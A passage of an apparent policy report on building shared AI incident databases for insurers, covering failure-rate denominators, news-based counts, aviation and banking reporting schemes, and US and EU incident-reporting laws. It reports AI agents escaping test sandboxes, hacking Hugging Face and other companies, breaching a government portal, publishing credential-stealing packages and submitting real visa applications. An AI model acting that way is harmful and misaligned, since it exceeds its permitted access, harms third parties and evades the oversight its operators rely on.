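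Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per inference presumably directs attention to the developer, and a rate per encounter to the hospital. The AI-assisted decision looks like the best of the three for a base rate, because it corresponds most closely to an opportunity for harm. But even a perfectly measured rate per decision would not show whether the AI caused the harm. Santoro points out that determining this requires a comparison with care given without AI.

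He also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the example concern uninsured patients, who suffer 10 of the 20 harmful events. Their rate is 1,000 harmful events per million decisions, nine times the rate of 111 for everyone else. The overall rate of 200 doesn't show this difference.

Adoption figures cannot serve as the denominator either. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose them and vendors do not report the volume.

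### Self-driving cars as a test of news-based counts

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one field that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies. Lin and colleagues are more cautious, for convincing reasons. The US road safety regulator's crash reports are not adjusted for exposure, and several reports may describe the same crash. Companies testing self-driving cars in California choose different vehicles, routes and conditions. A million miles on quiet suburban roads offers fewer chances to crash than a million miles in central San Francisco.

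The best comparisons therefore depend on data that only the operator has. Lin and colleagues give the example of a study that compared crashes by Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's access to its own mileage data made the study possible, but the company had an interest in the result. Members of an AI pool would have the same conflict of interest, so outsiders would need some way to check the exposure data that members submit.

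Even so, California's records are good enough to test how closely news coverage follows real events. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving car incidents, based on 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database and compared the monthly number of incidents with the state's mandatory collision reports. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

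The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. Press delays did not explain the weak correlation. Shifting one series by two months to allow for them raised it to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", by the level and trend of incidents, separately for the news-based and official data. The two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.062). The news-based database had no incidents in 54% of months, a phase that never occurred in the state's data, so the two could have matched in at most 46% of months.

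Reported collisions and incident counts in a database can diverge, as they did after Cruise, a robotaxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

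The study probably makes news coverage look somewhat worse than it is, because the two datasets do not cover the same events. The database includes incidents outside California and some that are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Small monthly counts also limit the correlation, even when coverage is unbiased. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered each one with the same 6% probability, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37. The observed correlation is even lower, so a pool should not use monthly news counts to track how often AI systems fail. The study does not rule out that news counts might work better over several years, or for failures so serious that journalists report nearly all of them.

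Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by miles driven. Mileage was available from December 2020 to November 2024, when there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was essentially flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 per million miles over the four years. That would be a large improvement if it were real, but the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

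The authors think the result suggests that growing use accounts for the number of incidents, rather than growing danger. The data are consistent with this, but also with no change in the rate. The numerator and denominator also differ in scope because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. According to Lin and colleagues, testing and commercial deployment have also had different reporting rules, so some commercial miles may be missing while crashes on those trips still reach the news.

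People who know the industry can learn more from the same entries. By reading the reports, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023, and they matched two of the most important shifts in the official collision data. They had already seen those data, so this was not an independent test, but it suggests that news reports can give rough information about exposure by showing where and when companies deployed a system.

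### A weaker proxy for deepfakes

Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) have no equivalent of miles driven. Santoro lists several possible denominators, including the number of fabricated files and the number of people who see them, but no registry records either number.

Abraham and colleagues instead used GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that users give to projects on the code-sharing website. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because tools become obsolete. In their model, they assumed that incidents would grow in proportion to this index, with adjustments for Google searches for "deepfake" and for a smooth trend over time. They then measured how far the actual number of incidents exceeded the model's prediction.

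The analysis covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The adjusted measure of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. The last eight months show a weakness of the proxy. Incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfake tools had become less harmful per use or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

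GitHub stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, and only loosely how much anyone uses it. Someone who stars a project may make thousands of deepfakes or none, and people who use a commercial app may never visit GitHub. The researchers still found the shift in 2022 when they halved the stars' weight every 6 or 12 months instead. This is only mildly reassuring, because every version relied on the same eight projects, and the model's time trend may have absorbed much of the difference between versions.

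Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with voice-cloning fraud. They didn't know how many people fraudsters had targeted, so they could estimate a trend only by counting a broad population that might be exposed. They call this a rather weak denominator.

### Comparing the growth of incidents and use

For their report on insurance for AI agents, Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile. They concluded that public data could not support an absolute rate, so they tried to answer the easier question of whether AI incidents are growing faster or slower than AI use. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, both covering 2023 to 2025. The table lists the components of each. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

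| Index | Component | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries on generative AI | Depends on media attention, and underreporting may be growing |
| Incidents | OpenAI's moderation actions and notices under EU rules, and its reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children | Rises when the company looks harder, and includes harm it prevented |
| Incidents | Accounts that Anthropic banned, and its reports to the same centre | Same weaknesses, with missing data for 2023 |
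| Incidents | Lawsuits about generative AI (173 over the three years) | Reflects the legal market, and allegations may be false |
| Usage | Monthly users of Google's Gemini | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| Usage | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Same weakness |
| Usage | Daily messages to ChatGPT | No figure for 2023 |
| Usage | Tokens processed across providers | Inflated by reasoning models and by AI in Google searches |
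| Usage | Business spending on model APIs, counted twice | Excludes in-house models and ignores falling prices |

The incident and usage indexes both equal 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage had therefore fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues tested this result by removing components and recalculating. With any one component missing, the ratio in 2025 was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. Of the 45 versions with one or two components missing, 44 showed a clear decline. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so the incident index relied only on the companies' own disclosures. It rose to 145.8, which Trout and colleagues attribute largely to missing data for 2023.

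Some of the sensitivity figures do not fit the description of the method. The paper describes each index as a simple average of its components. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. But removing the AI Incident Database raises it to 5.94. The components without data for 2023 presumably enter the index on some other basis, which partly determines the size of the decline.

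The choice of data matters even more. When Trout and colleagues divided AI Incident Database entries by business spending on APIs, the ratio fell to 8.7% of its original level over two years. When they divided OpenAI's moderation figures by the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell only to 87.5% between 2024 and 2025, because the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold. This is the only comparison whose numerator and denominator come from the same provider, but some of the moderation data cover only the EU. Better detection may also have increased the moderation figures while actual harm per message fell.

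A fall in the share of incidents that get reported could explain some of the decline in the main index. The authors suspect that journalists cover a smaller share of AI failures as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the effect of greater public interest. If the probability of an incident being reported had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have dropped by 80% with no change in the true incident rate. That would be a very steep fall in two years, so some real improvement seems likely, but its size is unknown without an estimate of the missing reports.

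An index like this cannot give an insurer a base rate, because it has no absolute level and combines deaths, lawsuits and banned accounts. It does support Trout and colleagues' recommendation to base premiums partly on how much AI a customer uses, and not only on its revenue or number of employees. They report anecdotal evidence that a company's AI use changes sharply when it moves from a pilot to full production. Its exposure could then multiply within a year while its workforce stays the same size.

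### What AI firms publish and withhold

AI companies mostly publish numbers of users and tokens. OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. That daily total would represent about 860 million tasks if a typical task takes 10,000 tokens, but fewer than 9 million if it takes a million, as a long agent task might. The token count is therefore of little use as a denominator for failures per task.

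Figures for agents have the same limitation. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its coding agent Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users. Weekly users had more than tripled with the release of a new model, while weekly tokens processed had grown fivefold. Tokens per user had therefore risen by up to two thirds, so if incidents per user had stayed the same, incidents per token would have fallen. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers, a rapidly growing group, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). If these newer users give the agent different kinds of work, its failure rate could change even if the software does not.

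Independent assessments confirm that much usage data is missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose how much their models are used, how many monthly users their main products have, how usage splits between consumers and businesses, and which countries people use the models in. Stanford University (2025), summarising the findings, called the entire industry "systemically opaque" about how people use models and how this affects society.

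Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more positive. It reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing usage information, although the rest of the field lagged behind. It also concluded that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, so privacy need not prevent a pool from collecting exposure data. But the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

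The most useful denominator for a pool would be the number of tasks or conversations of each type, for each version of a system, over the same period and customers as the incident reports. Companies seldom publish anything that specific, though OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal intent is an exception. Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, as of May 2026. Any error in applying OpenAI's percentage to other chatbots mattered more as OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% over 2024 and 2025.

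## Getting incidents reported

Even with sound definitions and complete exposure data, a pool will underestimate the incident rate if its members don't report every incident. Suppose a firm's agents fail harmfully 400 times in a year. Its staff notice 200, record 100 and submit 40 to the pool, so the reporting probability is 10%. Better monitoring would help staff notice more failures, but it would not make the firm more willing to submit them.

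### Why firms and employees hold back

Some incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay before the company noticed.

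Firms may not report incidents they know about because others can use a candid report against them. As Hoefer points out, a good report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need this information to prevent a repeat, but it also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor. Employees similarly worry that reporting could endanger their jobs, and publicity can hurt a firm even if nobody sues.

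Some firms disclose incidents late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

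The table matches the main obstacles with possible remedies.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the incident | Duty to monitor | Rare or hidden failures still escape |
| Fear of penalties or lawsuits | Limited immunity | A regulator's promise does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Fear of bad publicity | Confidentiality | Outsiders may recognise the firm from the details |
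| Distrust of the regulator | Independent recipient | The recipient cannot order repairs |
| Effort | Short forms, backed by a legal duty | Short reports say little about causes |
| No visible benefit | Feedback to the reporter | Requires expert staff |

### How NASA gets pilots to report their mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) combines most of these remedies. It grew out of a failure to share information between companies. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the fatal crash of Trans World Airlines flight 514 that December, but United shared it only internally.

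The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in May 1975 with its own reporting programme, and offered to waive disciplinary action against most people who reported promptly. Linda Connell, a later director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told General Aviation News (2012) that the FAA's programme received no reports. Pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences.

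The FAA then asked NASA to redesign the programme and receive the reports, and ASRS opened in April 1976. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. In an article by the pilots' association AOPA, Connell adds that naming NASA as the recipient helped more than naming just any third party outside the FAA would have. The change of recipient was probably decisive, because the FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, although NASA changed other parts of the programme too.

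A report goes through five steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic, dispatcher or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event online or on a paper form.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. They group reports of the same event and can send out an alert about an urgent hazard.
3. The analysts select some reports for full analysis. They may phone the reporter to clarify details, and then code the event and the factors that contributed to it.
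4. They delete the names of people and companies. They also return the identification strip, the top part of the form, to the reporter as proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy of it.
5. After a final check of the coding, the anonymous record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which William Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* distinguishes. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the reporter. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA also waives the penalty if it learns of the violation in another way. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

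- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA forwards them, with names attached, to accident investigators or the Department of Justice. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential. The FAA narrowed its original waiver in 1979, and he believed keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme.

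Reynard also thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. NASA therefore returns the strip with a letter of thanks, blank forms and a safety newsletter. Reports can also lead to quick repairs. After a NASA notice in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and about 2.07 million between 1976 and the end of that year. The monthly average rose from around 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. Air traffic grew, online forms made reporting easier, and, as the FAA notes, more workers came to trust the programme, so it is very unlikely that the increase means flying became 22 times more dangerous. The count fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights.

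The FAA warns that data from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some workers have never heard of the system, some groups are more motivated to report than others, and people are more likely to report events that seem severe. The FAA recommends using the data to identify hazards and the precursors of accidents.

Immunity can distort the data because it gives pilots a personal reason to report their own rule violations but not problems they notice, such as faulty signs. Suppose there are 1,000 rule violations and 1,000 faulty signs in a year, and pilots report 60% of the violations and 10% of the signs. The database would contain 600 violations and 100 faulty signs, although the two were equally common. An AI pool that protected only firms that had broken a rule could create the same bias.

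NASA says the number of reports on a topic is a lower bound on the number of events. This is reasonable if the reports are accurate and analysts have merged duplicates, but NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify the reports. The public database is a weaker guide to frequency than the full set of reports NASA receives, because it contains only those that analysts selected for full analysis.

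A lower bound on the failure rate is still useful to an insurer if it is higher than the rate the insurer assumed, because it shows that the premium is too low. Otherwise, the insurer learns almost nothing about whether the premium is high enough.

### AI reporting duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific use and never adapted it to the models those systems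 run on. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

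The threshold is high. LawAI lists four categories of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a catastrophe with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to evade its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

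According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, under essentially the same definition of an incident as California's law. The act also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect at the same time.

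The US federal government is still designing its process. In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that disclosure was mandatory. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement did not specify penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The task force has a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the rules may become clearer in early 2027.

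In 2026, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The incident can happen during development or testing and need not cause outside harm. An event does not count if an attacker directed the agent, for example through a prompt injection.

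The table compares the four regimes.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Starts in 2027 | Under design |
| Threshold | Serious harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under non-binding guidelines | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Essentially the same as California's | Loss of control, even without harm (voluntary guidance) |
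| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | NIST, NSA and CISA under the guidance |
| Can the recipient impose penalties? | Yes, through the Commission | No, the attorney general seeks them | Yes | Undecided |
| Collects exposure? | No | No | No | Undecided |

None of the three laws would produce a failure rate. According to LawAI, a developer in California has to give only the incident's date, the reason it meets the legal definition, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description of the event. The developer doesn't have to report how many tasks its systems performed, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

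A pool also couldn't simply add up the counts from different regimes, because an incident that counts in one may not count in another. A prompt injection that shut down a power grid could be a serious incident in the EU but would not be a control incident under the federal guidance. An agent that escaped its sandbox and did no damage could be a control incident but not a serious incident. To combine the underlying reports, a pool would have to reclassify each incident under the pool's own definition, which would require more detail than the California form provides.

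Access to the reports is also limited. California can share them with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers, and the public receives only an annual aggregate. The EU can share information with US regulators but has no duty to publish the reports. California's law offers one route to common standards because, according to the text on CounselStack, the state may recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, even if they do not require a report to California. This would spare firms some duplicate work, but California's count could fall just because firms were reporting to the federal government instead.

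Most of these arrangements also resemble the FAA's programme of 1975 more than NASA's. In the EU, the Commission receives the reports and can fine the developer, and New York's office will monitor and enforce. California formally separates the two jobs, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, can also see the reports. NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA because it sets technical standards and does not regulate. However, developers may be less candid if their reports also go to a security agency.

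### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these thresholds. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. No one had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. New York's law would probably not have covered the break-in either. The new federal definition clearly would, since the agents left their test environment without being told to.

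OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required this. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The case for a duty to notify depends mainly on the Commission's guidelines and its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

Whether the Act covers an incident also depends on which models took part. The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the hacking. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only the internal model had taken part, the Act might not have covered the break-in.

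A firm that reports an incident may still disclose too little about it. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and has been investigating the incident. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident, and LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason.

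The California result matters more than the EU one for estimating a base rate. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's threshold, so the count under SB 53 could be zero whether there had been no incidents or dozens of break-ins. A zero might also reflect poor compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

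### Near misses, internal use and safe harbours

After the summer's incidents, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposed rules requiring developers to preserve certain data, independent investigation of serious cases, and pilots of a *safe harbour*, which protects a firm from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.

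Near misses are valuable to a pool partly because they are common. Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year on average and better safeguards halve that rate. There is still a 26% chance of seeing two or more the following year, so nobody could be confident that the safeguards had worked. If near misses fell from 400 to 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Analysts would still need to check that firms had not reported a smaller share of them, and that the near misses had the same causes as the serious incidents.

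LawAI proposes requiring California developers to report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm results. Such events are a good basis for counting because two firms are more likely to agree on whether a model left its sandbox than on whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. LawAI also wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for them.

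OpenAI has also asked California to widen SB 53, though not as far. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably exclude a case that Hoefer describes. An Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The model crossed a boundary without compromising any systems, which looks like a control incident under the federal guidance.

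Safe harbours are harder to design for companies than for pilots. Few pilots violate the rules twice in five years, but a developer that runs millions of agents could do so in a week. A safe harbour that copied the FAA's five-year condition would soon exclude every large developer. Without such a limit, though, a firm could report the same fault every month and never fix it. A sensible compromise would protect the first report of a fault and withdraw the protection if the firm does not fix the fault within an agreed time.

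The US government appears to be moving towards a safe harbour. In mid-November, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page. Even if agencies follow this advice, companies could still face private lawsuits and state investigations, and California's attorney general has already announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI argues that regulators could go further by promising to focus on monitoring firms that report everything rather than on punishing them.

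### Combining three kinds of reporting

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. It found that relying on voluntary reporting in health care had left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare. But Reynard cautioned that mandatory systems may collect more reports but get superficial answers from people who distrust how others will use their answers.

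A legal duty to report, with a clear threshold, is therefore better for counting incidents, while confidential voluntary reports are better for learning why they happened. Reports from outsiders can reveal incidents that a developer missed or kept quiet. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. Outside reports matter even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the original developer may never see a failure. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy such models.

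Employees and contractors can also report incidents. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but according to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from that protection. This gap is significant when outside laboratories run some of the tests, as one did when Gemini hacked three companies.

The main objection is that wider reporting duties would create a lot of work and bury the important cases. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, described a similar problem in cybersecurity. She told a congressional hearing that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was "deluged" with unhelpful information, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. She wanted the agency to focus on the most serious threats and give firms regular feedback. Her members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow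 duty, but the concern is reasonable. AI developers were already examining tens of thousands of problematic actions by their models in September, and fully investigating each one would take an enormous amount of expert time.

Reports of minor incidents also distort comparisons if only some firms submit them. If two firms each have ten serious incidents and 1,000 trivial ones, and only one firm reports the trivial ones, that firm appears about 100 times more dangerous. ASRS can tolerate this problem because it is used to find hazards rather than rank airlines. Reynard argued that seemingly trivial reports can reveal a serious problem when analysts read them together.

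It is probably best to collect minor events as totals and serious ones as individual reports. For example, a developer could state each quarter that its agents made 420 blocked attempts to leave a sandbox in 3 million test runs. This takes far less effort than filing 420 separate reports, and because the developer also gives the number of runs, readers can calculate a rate of 140 attempts per million runs. The developer could add detailed accounts of a few cases that experts chose at random, so that others could check how it counted the attempts.

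California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Lawmakers could require the same summary to include counts of near misses and of the tasks or test runs in which they could have occurred. This would burden developers much less than a separate report for every event, and it would supply the exposure data that all three laws currently lack.

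## Running a shared database without exposing its members

A firm that submits an incident to a pool hands over evidence of its own failure. It will keep doing so only if rivals, plaintiffs and journalists cannot trace the record back to it. Banks have shared records of their operational losses since 2002 through their association, ORX.

### How ORX works

ORX is a non-profit organisation owned by its members. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 79 banks, and the database behind it contains 1,292,110 events with losses of €674 billion. Earlier, when ORX had 15 members, its chairman, Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, thought it needed between 20 and 30, according to *ORX seeks to double membership*.

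The rules described here come from ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011), in the version of July 2012. The current edition, ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), has more detailed categories for events and causes, and other details may also have changed. Under the 2012 rules, the data go through four steps every quarter:

1. Members upload their losses during a two-week window that opens at least six weeks after the quarter ends. They send their whole history each time, so they can correct old records.
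2. ORX tests the data for errors. If a record looks wrong, ORX asks the accounting firm PwC to contact the bank that sent it.
3. PwC passes on the bank's answer, and a working group decides whether the data are good enough to publish.
4. Members receive the pooled data. They can run benchmark reports, read the events line by line or download everything for their own analysis, as ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* explains.

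Using PwC as a go-between presumably lets ORX ask about a record without learning which bank sent it. Each member must also review its data once a year with an independent party, although that party can be another department of the same bank.

Banks report every event with a gross loss of at least €20,000. Losses with the same underlying cause count as one event. If a wrong price in a bank's system forces it to refund €50 to each of 1,000 customers, the bank reports one event of €50,000. If its staff make 1,000 unrelated mistakes that cost €50 each, it reports none of them.

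ORX measures exposure by gross income, which lets it compare banks of different sizes by their losses per €100 of income. The income must cover the same activities as the reported losses, so a bank that leaves out its US losses must also leave out its US income.

Several other rules protect the members' identities.

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Banks submit the country of each loss, but ORX groups countries into regions in its reports | Members might recognise the only large bank in a small country |
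| Past losses of new members enter the database only in special cycles with at least four banks | The rise in the total could show what one newcomer had lost |
| A bank's data stay in the database after it leaves | The fall in the total could show what the bank had lost, and trends would be distorted |
| A bank can wait until a lawsuit is settled before it reports the money it set aside for it | The plaintiff might obtain the figure and learn how much the bank expects to pay |

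ORX has been able to relax the rule on regions as the pool has grown. ORX's *Banking Loss Data Map Explorer* (2024) shows members a risk profile for each country, except those with few events or too few reporting firms.

Outside researchers get less detail. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, analysed more than 700,000 ORX events from 74 banks. They knew the region of each event and whether the bank was small, medium or large, but they could not link events to individual banks, so they could not tell whether ten similar losses came from ten banks or from one.

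### Why three large developers are hard to hide

Trout and colleagues call anonymising AI incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and point to successful schemes in aviation. But thousands of pilots report to NASA, whereas AI has very few large developers. Trout and colleagues themselves say that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

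Suppose three developers form a pool, and it publishes only the total number of serious incidents in a year, which is 20.

| Member | Incidents it filed | What it can deduce about the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | They filed 9 between them |
| B | 6 | They filed 14 between them |
| C | 3 | They filed 17 between them |

A now knows that neither rival filed more than nine incidents. If the press has already reported six incidents at B, A can also work out that C filed at most three. If A and B compare their figures, they know that C filed exactly three.

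A fourth developer, D, then joins and submits its incidents for the same year. The pool updates the total from 20 to 27, so anyone who saw both figures knows that D filed seven. ORX's four-bank minimum protects against this. If four firms had joined at the same time and raised the total by 15, an outsider would know only their combined figure. But four large AI developers may never be ready to join at once.

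Small members do little to hide large members' incident counts either. Suppose three large developers file 100 incidents each and ten small ones file one each, for a total of 310. A large developer can subtract its own 100 and guess that nearly all of the remaining 210 came from its two main rivals.

Publishing the number of tasks performed makes the problem worse. Large banks publish their income anyway, but AI developers seldom reveal how many tasks their systems perform. If the pool of three also publishes a total of 10 million tasks, and A performed 4 million of them, A can work out that its rivals performed 6 million and had a combined incident rate of 1.5 per million tasks.

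The description of an incident can identify a firm even when the numbers don't. Kiss and Homolya (2013) point out in *On the optimal design of operational risk data consortia* that a bank can avoid this by keeping its descriptions vague, but that other banks then learn less from them. For AI, a record of 700 agents coordinating an attack through a message board would identify OpenAI immediately. The organisation that holds the data, the *custodian*, could keep the full record and show members a less specific version. For example, a developer might submit the exact model version, and other members would see only "general-purpose agent". Those members then couldn't tell whether one version failed much more often than another.

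A pool of deployers, such as hospitals and retailers, could hide its members much more easily because there are so many deployers. However, deployers often know less about what the model did. Many would also use the same three providers, so a table of incidents by provider could damage providers that never joined the pool.

A pool can be smaller than ORX and still be viable. Kiss and Homolya knew of no banking consortium with fewer than 11 members, but six insurers had signed up to ORX's separate insurance pool before it opened in 2015, according to *ORX launches insurance loss data sharing service*. The insurance pool now has more than 20 members and 13,000 events, according to ORX's *Global Insurance Loss Data Service*.

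### Suppressing small numbers

The simplest technical protection is to leave small numbers out of published tables. Suppose a pool decides not to publish any count below five, and has the following data:

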